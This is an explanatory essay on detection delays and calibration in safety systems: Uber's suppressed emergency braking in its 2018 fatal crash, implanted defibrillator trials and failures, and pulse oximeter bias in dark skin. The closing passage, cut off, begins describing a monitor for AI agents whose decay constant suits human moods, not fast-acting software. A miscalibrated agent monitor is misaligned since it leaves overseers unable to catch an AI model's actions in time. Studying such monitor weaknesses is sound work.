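Rear-end crashes caused by braking are a serious concern. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives the example of an automated car that brakes hard for a pedestrian and gets hit from behind. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not break these down by cause, so the figures don't show how many followed needless braking.

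The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since a system under development will produce false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with not braking when braking could only lessen a crash, because both removed protection and Uber had not put enough other protection in their place. The NTSB's two technical accounts give Uber's reason for having a delay, but no calculation or trial that led to one second rather than, say, 0.3. They also give no false-alarm rate for hard braking, which is needed to weigh the delay's benefit against the protection it removed.

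The danger of rear-end crashes also doesn't justify the whole design. Sounding an alert at the start of the one-second delay would not have slowed the car, so it would not have put drivers behind at risk. It might have annoyed operators or taught them to ignore alerts, but that is a separate problem, which Uber could have measured with the operators it already had. The argument is even weaker for the rule against reducing a crash's severity, because by the time that rule applied, the software had had a second to check the hazard and still predicted a collision.

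### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. Before resuming, it shortened the suppression period in steps, checking the effects, and then removed it. The car would now brake hard even if that could only reduce the severity of a crash, and the limit on how quickly braking could build up rose from 5 to 20 m/s² per second. The software also kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and it accounted for the possibility of jaywalking. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and then kept Volvo's braking system on.

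Uber reported no increase in false alarms or needless hard braking, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe. The braking needed to stop within a given distance grows with the square of the speed. If the software wrongly detects an obstacle 20 metres ahead, stopping in time requires braking at about 10 m/s² at 45 mph, which is an emergency under the old definition. At 25 mph it requires about 3 m/s², which is ordinary braking. A car at the lower speed would therefore have fewer false emergencies with or without the delay, so the result does not show whether the delay was necessary at 45 mph.

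Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. In this simulation, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

The simulation supports the changes to classification and path prediction, but it provides almost no evidence about the delay. Stopping from 45 mph within 88 metres requires a deceleration of only about 2.3 m/s². Under the old rules, that would not have counted as an emergency, so the car would have braked without delay.

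### How much the delay contributed

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what different rules would have achieved in the last 1.2 seconds, assuming that Herzberg was still in the car's path when it reached her.

| Rules | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As they were | 39 mph |
| No delay, but still no hard braking to lessen a crash | slightly under 39 mph, unless the earlier alert helped |
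| One-second delay, then hard braking | at least 37 mph |
| No delay, hard braking within the old limits | about 30 mph |
| No delay, hard braking with the new build-up limit | about 22 mph |
| No delay, the car's full braking power at once | stops just short of her |

Uber had to change both the delay and the rule on braking after it to gain much. Without the delay, the software would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed hard braking after it, only 0.2 seconds would have remained to brake. The limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. At 5 m/s² per second, braking takes 1.4 seconds to rise from zero to the 7 m/s² maximum, which is longer than the car had left.

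The last row is optimistic. If the brakes had taken even 0.3 seconds to act, the car would have hit her at about 19 mph. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a blog post based on the preliminary findings, calculated a result similar to the last row's, with the car stopping inches short of her or barely touching her.

A slower car would have given Herzberg more time to get clear. Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency. The simulated car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that prompt, hard braking could well have saved her life even after the misclassifications.

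The NTSB nevertheless found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It rarely reviewed videos of its operators, and about five months before the crash it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

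Green rejects this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that the operator's inattention was a predictable result of asking one person to watch a reliable machine repeat a route she had completed 73 times. He calls the delay "a feature, not a bug", and argues that both Uber and Herzberg had better opportunities to prevent the crash than she did. The NTSB itself cites research showing that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and get worse as the machine fails less often. That research undermines the case for the delay whichever cause ranks first, because every improvement in Uber's software would have made the operator less likely to be watching during the second when the car did not brake.

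## Implanted defibrillators: detection delays tested in a randomized trial

Like Uber's test cars, implanted defibrillators wait before they act, but doctors have run several trials to test how long the defibrillators should wait. In the best-known trial, doctors randomly assigned settings to 1,500 patients and compared how many died under each setting.

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered device that usually sits under the skin of the chest, with a wire running into the heart. It treats two fast rhythms of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In ventricular tachycardia, the ventricles beat too fast, and the rhythm may stop on its own or get worse. In ventricular fibrillation, they quiver without pumping blood, and the patient dies within minutes unless a shock restores a normal rhythm.

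### How the device decides to treat

1. The device measures the interval between each heartbeat and the next.
2. It counts an interval as fast if it is shorter than a limit. A threshold of 200 beats per minute (bpm) corresponds to a limit of 300 ms.
3. It waits until the fast rhythm has lasted long enough. Some makers' devices require a certain number of fast intervals, such as 18 of the last 24. Others look for 8 fast intervals out of 10 and then start a timer.
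4. It usually tries antitachycardia pacing first, a burst of painless electrical pulses that can interrupt a tachycardia. If that fails, it gives a shock.

Doctors can program several zones, so that a very fast rhythm gets a shorter wait than a moderately fast one.

Cardiologists call a treatment "inappropriate" if a false alarm triggered it, such as a fast rhythm that came from the heart's upper chambers. An "appropriate" treatment responds to a real ventricular arrhythmia, but may still be unnecessary if the arrhythmia was about to stop.

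### Short waits and unnecessary shocks

*Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* recounts that doctors in the early years programmed ICDs to shock patients quickly. They assumed that every fast ventricular rhythm needed immediate treatment. But the cardiologist Maurizio Gasparini and colleagues found that 66% of fibrillation episodes and 91% of fast tachycardia episodes ended on their own within 30 beats, or nine seconds at 200 bpm. The Hospitalist reported that two major manufacturers were still selling devices with a default wait of only 2–3 seconds for fibrillation.

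The rate threshold has a different history, which Wilkoff, Fauchier and colleagues (2015) describe in *2015 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/SOLAECE expert consensus statement*. The first patients had already survived a dangerous arrhythmia, so doctors could set the threshold slightly below its rate. Later, doctors began implanting ICDs for primary prevention, in people who were at risk but had never had a dangerous arrhythmia. For these patients, doctors had no recorded rate to base the threshold on.

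*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* notes that inappropriate shocks are painful, can cause anxiety and may set off an arrhythmia. In the MADIT II trial, patients who received inappropriate shocks also had twice the risk of death. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* attributes this to the shocks, which can weaken the heart muscle and lead to blood clots. Wilkoff and colleagues think shocks are probably a sign of a sicker heart, although shocks also release troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Comparing patients who happened to receive shocks with those who didn't can't show which explanation is right.

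### The MADIT-RIT trial

*Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (Moss, Schuger and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2012) reported the MADIT-RIT trial. All 1,500 patients had ICDs for primary prevention. Boston Scientific made the devices and funded the trial. The table shows how long the devices waited at each heart rate after first counting 8 fast intervals out of 10.

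| Group | 170–199 bpm | 200–249 bpm | 250 bpm and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (514 patients) | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate (500 patients) | no treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed (486 patients) | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The researchers followed the patients for an average of 1.4 years. The main outcome was the first inappropriate treatment, either pacing or a shock. The hazard ratios below compare each group's event rate with the conventional group's, so 0.21 means the event happened at about a fifth of the conventional group's rate. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

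| Outcome | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Hazard ratio | – | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Died from any cause | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Hazard ratio | – | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

Both new settings reduced inappropriate treatment (P < 0.001 for each). The reduction in deaths was statistically significant in the high-rate group (P = 0.01) but not in the delayed group (P = 0.06), whose confidence interval just includes 1. The two groups' intervals overlap almost entirely, so this difference in significance doesn't show that the high-rate setting is better than the delayed one.

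The reason for the lower death rate is unclear. Fewer shocks may not explain it, because most of the treatments avoided were pacing. The share of patients with inappropriate shocks fell only from 4% to 2% in the high-rate group, and the delayed group had no significant reduction in appropriate or inappropriate shocks. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that pacing may also do harm, and calls the results "hypothesis generating". There were only 34 deaths in the conventional group and 16 in the high-rate group, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the trial's estimate.

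### Why random assignment is stronger evidence

A researcher could instead have replayed recorded heart rhythms through the detection rules and counted how many treatments each delay would have avoided. This takes little effort and can test hundreds of delays. But the recordings, like the gynaecological ward's alarm logs, can't show whether an arrhythmia that the device treated would otherwise have stopped by itself or killed the patient.

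MADIT-RIT avoided this problem by withholding treatment for longer in some patients and observing what happened. The researchers assigned the settings at random, so sicker patients were no more likely to end up in one group than another. The trial also counted deaths from all causes, so a death from an untreated arrhythmia counted against the longer wait even if nobody had recognized the cause, and any death caused by the treatments counted against the shorter wait. Replaying recordings can't measure either kind of harm.

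### What three groups cannot show

The trial compared three combinations of settings, so its results don't show how much each individual change contributed. Devices in the high-rate group did not treat rhythms below 200 bpm, and they waited 2.5 seconds instead of 1 before treating faster rhythms. In the delayed group, all three waits were longer than in the conventional group.

The trial also provides little evidence about waits between those it tested. For a rhythm of 180 bpm, it tested 2.5 and 60 seconds. A 15-second wait might avoid nearly all the unnecessary treatments, or the risk of fainting might rise sharply after 30 seconds. Drawing a straight line between the two tested values would assume that the effects change steadily with the length of the wait, which the trial did not test.

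Testing many values this way would require very large trials. If the true death rates under two settings were 3.2% and 4.9%, as in the high-rate and delayed groups, a trial would need about 2,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Death rates under neighbouring settings would presumably differ by less, so comparing them would require even more patients.

Doctors have tried other values outside randomized trials. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 primary-prevention patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 bpm. Researchers attributed no deaths to the programming. This is somewhat reassuring, but every patient had the same threshold, so the registry can't show whether more or fewer would have died with a lower threshold.

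### ADVANCE III

A larger trial, ADVANCE III, better isolated the effect of the wait. It enrolled 1,902 patients between 2008 and 2010 and used Medtronic devices that waited until either 18 of 24 intervals or 30 of 40 were fast. The median follow-up was 12 months, according to Cardiovascular Business.

Patients with the longer detection delay had 346 treatments, compared with 557 in the standard group. NEJM's *Longer Detection Time Helps Prevent Unnecessary ICD Shocks* (2013) reports a rate ratio of 0.63 (confidence interval 0.51 to 0.78). The longer-delay group had 42% less pacing and 23% fewer shocks, though the difference in shocks narrowly missed statistical significance. It also had fewer hospital admissions, 42 per 100 patients per year compared with 52, according to MDedge.

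Fainting was more common with the longer wait, at 3.1 episodes per 100 patients per year compared with 1.9. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial had too few fainting episodes to rule out a real increase. Wilkoff and colleagues' conclusion that the longer wait did not make fainting worse is therefore too strong.

Unlike MADIT-RIT, ADVANCE III found no significant difference in deaths. American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) suggests that the different lengths of delay may explain this. Converting the settings of both trials to seconds makes the suggestion plausible:

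| Trial and group | Time to detect a rhythm of 200 bpm |
|---|---|
| MADIT-RIT, conventional | 3.4 seconds |
| MADIT-RIT, high-rate | 4.9 seconds |
| ADVANCE III, standard | 5.4 seconds |
| ADVANCE III, long | 9.0 seconds |
| MADIT-RIT, delayed | 14.4 seconds |

Devices in the standard group of ADVANCE III already waited longer at this rate than those in the high-rate group of MADIT-RIT. If most of the benefit comes from the first extra second or two, the longer delay tested in ADVANCE III could add little. MADIT-RIT may also have overestimated the benefit by chance.

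*ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (American College of Cardiology, 2017) reports a later analysis of 545 ADVANCE III patients with single-chamber devices, which found fewer deaths with the longer wait. This subgroup result is weak evidence because the whole trial found no difference. PROVIDE, a randomized trial of 1,670 patients, is better evidence. It found that a package of longer waits and higher thresholds reduced deaths by about 30%. A pooled analysis of six studies, including all three trials, also found a reduction of about 30%.

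### From trials to general advice

Wilkoff and colleagues wrote the 2015 consensus statement for four international heart-rhythm societies. They recommend setting the device to detect a fast rhythm only after it has lasted 6–12 seconds or 30 intervals, and setting the slowest rate it treats between 185 and 200 bpm in primary prevention.

This advice extended the trial results to other patients. MADIT-RIT and PROVIDE enrolled only primary-prevention patients, who had not yet had a dangerous arrhythmia. The only trial patients who had already had one were 477 in ADVANCE III, a quarter of its participants. In this subgroup, the longer wait cut appropriate shocks by 36%, and the rates of death and of fainting from arrhythmias were similar with either wait. The statement recommends the same wait for both kinds of patient but grades the evidence lower for those with a previous arrhythmia.

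The advice also applied results from one maker's devices to other makers' devices. Each trial used a single maker's devices, and some makers had no devices in any of the trials. Wilkoff and colleagues acknowledge "compromises and potential pitfalls" in producing general guidelines from such studies. They converted counts of intervals into seconds and chose a range of thresholds wide enough to include the values from good trials. The top of that range, 200 bpm, came from Boston Scientific devices. Studies of Medtronic devices had used 182 to 188 bpm, and PROVIDE had used 180 bpm with St. Jude Medical devices.

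### Ten patients whose devices did not treat them in time

*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes ten patients whose ICDs worked as designed but failed to give a timely shock for a life-threatening arrhythmia. Five died, four needed shocks from an external defibrillator, and the implanted device eventually rescued one. In seven of the ten, the threshold followed the general advice, but no published trial had tested it on that manufacturer's devices.

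A threshold of 200 bpm doesn't have the same effect in every device. The electrical signals of fibrillation vary in size, and a device can miss the small ones. Each missed signal merges two short intervals into one long interval, so the heart seems slower than it is. Boston Scientific devices tolerate up to 40% slow intervals when detecting fibrillation, while Medtronic devices tolerate 25%. If 30% of intervals appear slow, a Boston Scientific device can still detect fibrillation, but a Medtronic device may not.

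One patient, a 66-year-old man, had a St. Jude device with a threshold of 190 bpm, or 315 ms. Two months earlier, the device had stopped an episode of fibrillation with a single shock. This time it detected fibrillation and charged for a shock, but it missed several beats. As programmed, it cancelled the shock after five slow intervals in a row, the last of which was 332 ms long. With the threshold from the St. Jude trial, 180 bpm or 333 ms, that interval would not have counted as slow and the device would have delivered the shock. Paramedics restarted his heart 13 minutes after he collapsed, but he died of brain damage.

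Another man's Medtronic device had a detection threshold of 200 bpm for 30 of 40 intervals. His tachycardia hovered around the threshold and turned into fibrillation during 46 minutes of recordings, and the device never treated it. A threshold of 182 bpm, which trials had tested on Medtronic devices, would have detected the tachycardia. In a third patient, a feature that detects broken wires misread the signals and lengthened the wait from 18 of 24 intervals to 30 of 40.

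The untested threshold was often the main problem, and the longer wait made it worse because it gives a device more chances to miss beats before it reaches the required count.

The cases don't show how common such failures are. At the two hospitals that tracked all deaths, 47 patients with ICDs died during the study period, nine of them suddenly. Five of those nine died of untreated fibrillation even though their devices were programmed as recommended. The studies of maker-specific settings reported no deaths from untreated arrhythmias among 6,414 patients. By the 3/n rule, this puts the risk below about 1 in 2,100 over the length of those studies, if the researchers recognized every such death. Thøgersen and colleagues had no comparison group, and they call their series too small to be conclusive. They recommend using settings with proven benefit for each maker's devices, even where the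 general advice permits others.

### The reply, and current practice

The consensus group responded with revised settings for each manufacturer's devices. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, maintain that the trial findings apply beyond the makers and models tested, although nobody had formally tested this. They also point out that doctors record every failure to treat in detail, while a patient who avoids an unnecessary shock never knows it. Because of this bias, they give randomized trials and large registries more weight than individual cases.

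That is a good argument for longer waits and higher thresholds in general, but a weaker one for any particular number. No trial had tested 200 bpm with Medtronic's stricter counting, so the trials can't outweigh the cases on that point. Thøgersen and colleagues add that unnecessary treatment was already rare at the tested settings, so there is little to gain from going beyond them.

In March 2026, Perrotta, Calò and colleagues still judged Italian practice against the 2015 statement and its 2019 update in *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery*. They studied 4,021 patients with Boston Scientific devices. Before 2020, only 0.3% of devices met all the criteria for high-rate programming. In June 2020 the company changed its default settings to make such programming easier, and by 2023 the share had reached 15%. Doctors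 rarely changed the settings later. Only 14 devices in the study had the full delayed-therapy settings, so the longest delays tested in MADIT-RIT have rarely been used in Italy.

US reports of arrhythmias left untreated by normally working ICDs rose faster than the number of implants between 2019 and 2023. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review led from Barts Heart Centre in London, examines whether higher thresholds and longer waits are responsible. The reports don't establish this, since doctors may simply have become more aware of the problem. Barts uses a modified version of the consensus settings. An internal review in 2020 reassured the clinic, finding no undetected arrhythmias in 849 patients over an average of 20 months. Barts has since identified six patients, out of more than 4,000, who died unexpectedly without the shocks they needed.

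The two findings are compatible. If about 6 in 4,000 patients had such a failure, a review of 849 would have more than a one-in-four chance of finding none. Six is also a minimum, because hospitals rarely check an ICD after the patient dies. In another trial, MADIT-CRT, researchers checked the devices of 24 patients who had died suddenly, and six of the devices had not responded satisfactorily to an arrhythmia. The review recommends checking every device after death, preferably within 24 to 48 hours, before newer recordings overwrite the fatal episode.

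## Pulse oximeters: a calibration curve that did not fit every patient

Some of the defibrillators failed because doctors used a threshold tested on one maker's devices on another's. Similarly, pulse oximeter makers fit a calibration curve to a small group of healthy volunteers, and hospitals then rely on it for every patient. The monitor applies its alarm limits and delays to the number this curve produces, so an error in the curve affects the alarms too.

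### From light to a percentage

Oxygen saturation is the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The review *Pulse Oximetry* explains that haemoglobin absorbs more infrared light and less red light when it carries oxygen. A finger clip sends both kinds of light through the tissue, usually at wavelengths of 660 and 940 nanometres, and measures how much comes out.

Skin, bone and veins absorb a steady amount of light. Arteries swell with each heartbeat and briefly absorb a little more. In 1972 Takuo Aoyagi found a way to use this pulse to separate the arterial blood from everything else. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part. It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

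R = (red pulse ÷ steady red) / (infrared pulse ÷ steady infrared)

*Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones* points out that, in theory, skin colour has no effect on R. If pigment absorbs half of the red light, it halves both the pulse and the steady level, so their ratio stays the same.

The device then converts R into a saturation. *A comparative study of accuracy in major adaptive filters*, on sleep apnoea tests, gives a common formula:

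saturation = 110 − 25R

Suppose the infrared signal pulses by 2.0% of its steady level and the red signal by 1.68%. R is 0.84, the reading is 89%, and an alarm set to sound below 90% goes off. If something shrinks the red pulse to 1.60%, a change of less than a thousandth of the steady red light, R falls to 0.80, the reading rises to 90%, and the alarm stays silent.

### Why theory does not supply the curve

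According to the Beer–Lambert law, the light a substance absorbs depends on its concentration, the distance the light travels through it, and a constant specific to the substance and the colour of the light. Scientists have measured these constants for haemoglobin. If red and infrared light travelled equally far through the blood, the distance would cancel out of R, and a designer could calculate the saturation from these constants, without an experiment.

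But tissue scatters light, and the two colours take paths of different lengths. *Critical analysis of the relationship between arterial saturation and the ratio-of-ratios* derives a roughly straight line from R to saturation, whose constants depend on one unknown, the ratio of the infrared path length to the red path length. If the true ratio were 0.65, the value in one of the paper's examples, then with standard absorption constants a device that assumed equal paths would show about 94% for a patient at 100%, and about 73% for a patient at 85%.

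Makers therefore calibrate their oximeters on healthy volunteers. The volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while the makers take samples of their arterial blood and measure the samples' saturation with a laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter. The makers then fit a curve from R to the measured saturation. *Effect of Skin Pigmentation and Finger Choice on Accuracy of Oxygen Saturation* reports that each maker uses its own volunteers and keeps its curve secret.

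The sleep apnoea study also used a formula from the sample code of a chip maker, Maxim Integrated. The two formulas give quite different answers for the same R:

| R | 110 − 25R | Chip maker's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| 0.8 | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 1.0 | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| 1.2 | 80.0% | 66.4% |

Curves can legitimately differ between devices, because small differences in wavelength and in the sensor's geometry change R.

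### Evidence from hospital records

According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, Bickler and colleagues reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin. They later found that the error was greatest at saturations below 80%.

The problem became widely known in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. Their main cohort was 1,333 White and 276 Black patients receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital. They looked for hidden low oxygen, defined as a true saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. They found it in 11.7% of the readings in that range from Black patients (95% confidence interval 8.5% to 16.0%) and 3.6% of those from White patients (2.7% to 4.7%). Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation hardly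 changed the result. In a second cohort, from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%.

Other records show the same pattern. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found hidden low oxygen in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from White children. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study by Henry and colleagues of 26,603 intensive care patients, with rates of 6.2% for Black patients, 3.6% for White patients, and 6.6% for Asian and American Indian patients.

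These studies have common weaknesses. They used recorded race as a stand-in for skin colour, the paired measurements were often minutes apart, and most studies pooled readings from several makers' oximeters.

### Prospective studies

Two recent studies avoided most of these weaknesses by measuring skin colour directly. The first, EquiOx, took place in the intensive care unit of a San Francisco hospital. MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* reports that the study covered 631 patients and 1,760 pairs of measurements, though only 14% of the patients had dark skin. Readings were often too low, but less so in darker skin, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025). On average, the oximeters could therefore look more accurate for patients with dark skin. But Hendrickson, who led the study, told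 the American College of Cardiology (2025) that these patients more often had readings above the true value, which can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) help to explain this in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to people with Covid at home. Staff in 24 intensive care units recorded oximeter readings immediately before taking arterial blood, which produced 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 patients, 150 of them with dark skin. All five models tended to read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. Darker skin raised the readings at all saturations, which made them more accurate when the patient's oxygen was high and less accurate when it was low.

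Readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin, depending on the model, but low saturation was missed much more often in dark skin. The home scheme told people to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the reading was above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and in 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. The rate for dark skin was at least 2.3 times the rate for light skin on every model, and 7.1 times on one. False alarms were less common in dark skin.

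A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92%, and readings follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of readings will be above 94%. If a bias adds 1 point to every reading, that share rises to 31%.

This bias barely changes the usual measure of accuracy, the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. In the example, the bias raises it only from 2.0 to 2.2 points. The international standard for pulse oximeters relies on this measure alone, requires data from only ten people and doesn't mention skin tone.

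### Studies that found little or no effect

*Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review from 2024, found that 9 of 18 prospective clinical studies reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. Only one of the 400 participants in the largest of these nine studies had dark skin, so that study could compare only light and medium tones.

*Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* is harder to dismiss. It pooled more than 10,000 data points from nine studies of one device. The only statistically significant difference in bias between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations of 70% to 80%. That device may be better than the five that Martin and colleagues tested.

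*Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* compared 4,030 pairs of readings from 579 patients at one hospital. Average errors differed by at most about 1 point between grades of skin colour, and the researchers found no clinically significant association. However, the English study found that gaps of about that size were accompanied by large differences in missed cases.

Sleep Review reports that a feasibility study of Masimo oximeters found no hidden low oxygen in 50 intensive care patients. By the 3/n rule, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the upper limit for patients with dark skin alone would be higher. A trial with 502 patients is due to follow.

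### Competing explanations

The delay between the oximeter reading and the blood sample can't be the main explanation for the gap, because Martin and colleagues took the two measurements almost simultaneously and still found a gap. A patient's saturation can fall during the delay, which would look like hidden low oxygen, and this probably inflated the rates in the hospital records for everyone. But it would create a gap between groups only if the delays or the swings in oxygen differed between them. In the study of children, the median delay was four minutes for both Black and White patients.

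Another explanation is that the calibration volunteers had mostly light skin. Past rules allowed this. In 2013 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, asked for at least ten people in a test, including at least two with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. But this can only be part of the explanation, because if skin colour really cancelled out of R, a curve fitted to light-skinned volunteers would work just as well for everyone else.

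An experiment on live pigs suggests why it doesn't cancel out. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment makes red-light absorption respond less to changes in oxygen, so R rises too little as saturation falls. Suppose R starts at 0.4 at full saturation and rises 10% less than it should. With the formula 110 − 25R, a patient at 88% would get a reading of 89.2%, and a patient at 80% would get 82%. The error grows as oxygen falls, as Bickler and colleagues saw in volunteers.

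The light source may also contribute. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* describes a simulation by Bierman and colleagues in which the bias depended on how wide a range of wavelengths the source emitted.

Poor blood flow to the fingers makes the error worse. *Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems*, by Gudelunas and colleagues, compares a Masimo and a Nellcor device on healthy volunteers. In people with both dark skin and low blood flow, there was hidden low oxygen in 30.2% of the Masimo readings and 7.9% of the Nellcor readings. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation, which could explain why the problem is more visible in intensive care than in laboratory tests. Studies have also used different devices on patients with different circulation, which could explain some of the disagreement between them.

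The optical and blood-flow explanations are compatible, and unrepresentative volunteers explain why makers' tests didn't reveal the problem earlier. It isn't clear how much each contributes in a given device, and the makers' secrecy about their calibration curves makes this harder to find out.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2025, the FDA proposed much stricter tests for pulse oximeters. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends that makers test each new oximeter on at least 150 healthy adults and collect at least 3,000 pairs of measurements. These adults should not have taken part in calibrating the device, because a calibration curve will fit the people whose data produced it.

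The draft uses two measures of skin tone. An assessor first matches the participant's forehead to one of the ten shades on the Monk Skin Tone scale. At least a quarter of participants should fall in each of three groups: shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. An instrument also measures the skin's lightness and yellowness, which give a number called the individual typology angle. In the English study, this was 46° for a typical patient with light skin and −44° for one with dark skin. At least half of the darkest group should have an angle of −50° or lower, so that makers can't fill the group with people whose skin is only just dark enough to qualify.

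To pass, a device needs a root mean square error below 3 points. At saturations above 85%, its bias must also differ by less than 1.5 points, both between the Monk groups and over a 100° change in the angle. Between 70% and 85%, the limit for both differences is 3.5 points. Makers should show with statistical significance that a device meets these limits, so one whose measured gap is only just under the limit would fail.

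Martin and colleagues consider the 1.5-point limit too lenient, because gaps no larger than that led to large differences in missed cases. Their worst model would probably fail, since a gap of 1.5 points over 90° is about 1.7 over 100°. But a model with a gap of 0.6 points could pass, and all five models missed low oxygen at least twice as often in dark skin. A limit on missed cases near the usual alarm thresholds would address the harm more directly. Another weakness is that the draft uses healthy volunteers, who seldom have the poor circulation of very sick patients.

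The guidance is still a draft, and even a final version would not be legally binding. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters only as "under construction". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency made finalizing the guidance a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, meaning it will do so if resources permit.

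### Recalibration, correction or better optics

The simplest remedy is to fit a new curve to a more diverse group of volunteers. But if the same R corresponds to different saturations in light and dark skin, no single curve can be accurate for both. In the example above, with a 1-point gap between two groups, lowering every reading by half a point would cut the share of missed cases from 31% to 23% in one group and from 16% to 11% in the other. The gap between the groups would remain, and everyone would get more false alarms. Raising the alarm limit for all patients has the same drawback, and the number of alarms can grow quickly, as the hospital data on alarm settings showed.

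A correction factor based on race would be crude, since the single-hospital study of 579 patients found that skin colour varied widely within each racial group. One based on measured skin tone would be better, but it would also have to depend on the device and the saturation. Martin and colleagues conclude that their results can't support one clinical rule for all oximeters.

Correcting the average error also leaves the random error in place. In the English study, the oximeters' ability to distinguish low from adequate oxygen tended to decline with darker skin whatever threshold the researchers used, so shifting the readings cannot fix it.

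Doctors also cannot safely rely on one blood test to correct an oximeter for an individual patient. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that, in veterans' hospitals, a good match between an oximeter and a blood sample was a less reliable sign that later readings would be accurate in Black patients than in White patients.

Better optics could reduce the error at its source. Philips (2026) announced a sensor with a modified optical design, and says its accuracy varied by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin at saturations of 85% to 100%. Medtronic has received clearance for a new signal processor designed to work more consistently across skin tones. Both accounts come from the companies themselves. Philips's figures come from studies that lowered participants' oxygen under controlled conditions, so the figures don't show how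 the sensor performs in very sick patients.

A more radical approach would replace the fitted curve with a derived one. *Pulse Oximetry with Two Infrared Wavelengths without Calibration in Extracted Arterial Blood* (Yossef Hay, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) uses two infrared wavelengths instead of one red and one infrared. Light at similar wavelengths takes paths of similar length, so the unknown ratio in the theory should be close to 1. Pigment also absorbs much less infrared light than red. But oxygen changes the absorption of the two infrared wavelengths by more similar amounts, so small measurement errors affect the result more.

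## An AI agent monitor whose decay time was set for human moods

In June 2026, Modgil described a monitor for AI agents whose main constant sets how quickly a person's frustration is supposed to fade. The monitor applied this constant to software that can take dozens of actions a minute. The mismatch is greater than with oximeters, whose makers calibrated their curves on people, though not always on people like their patients.

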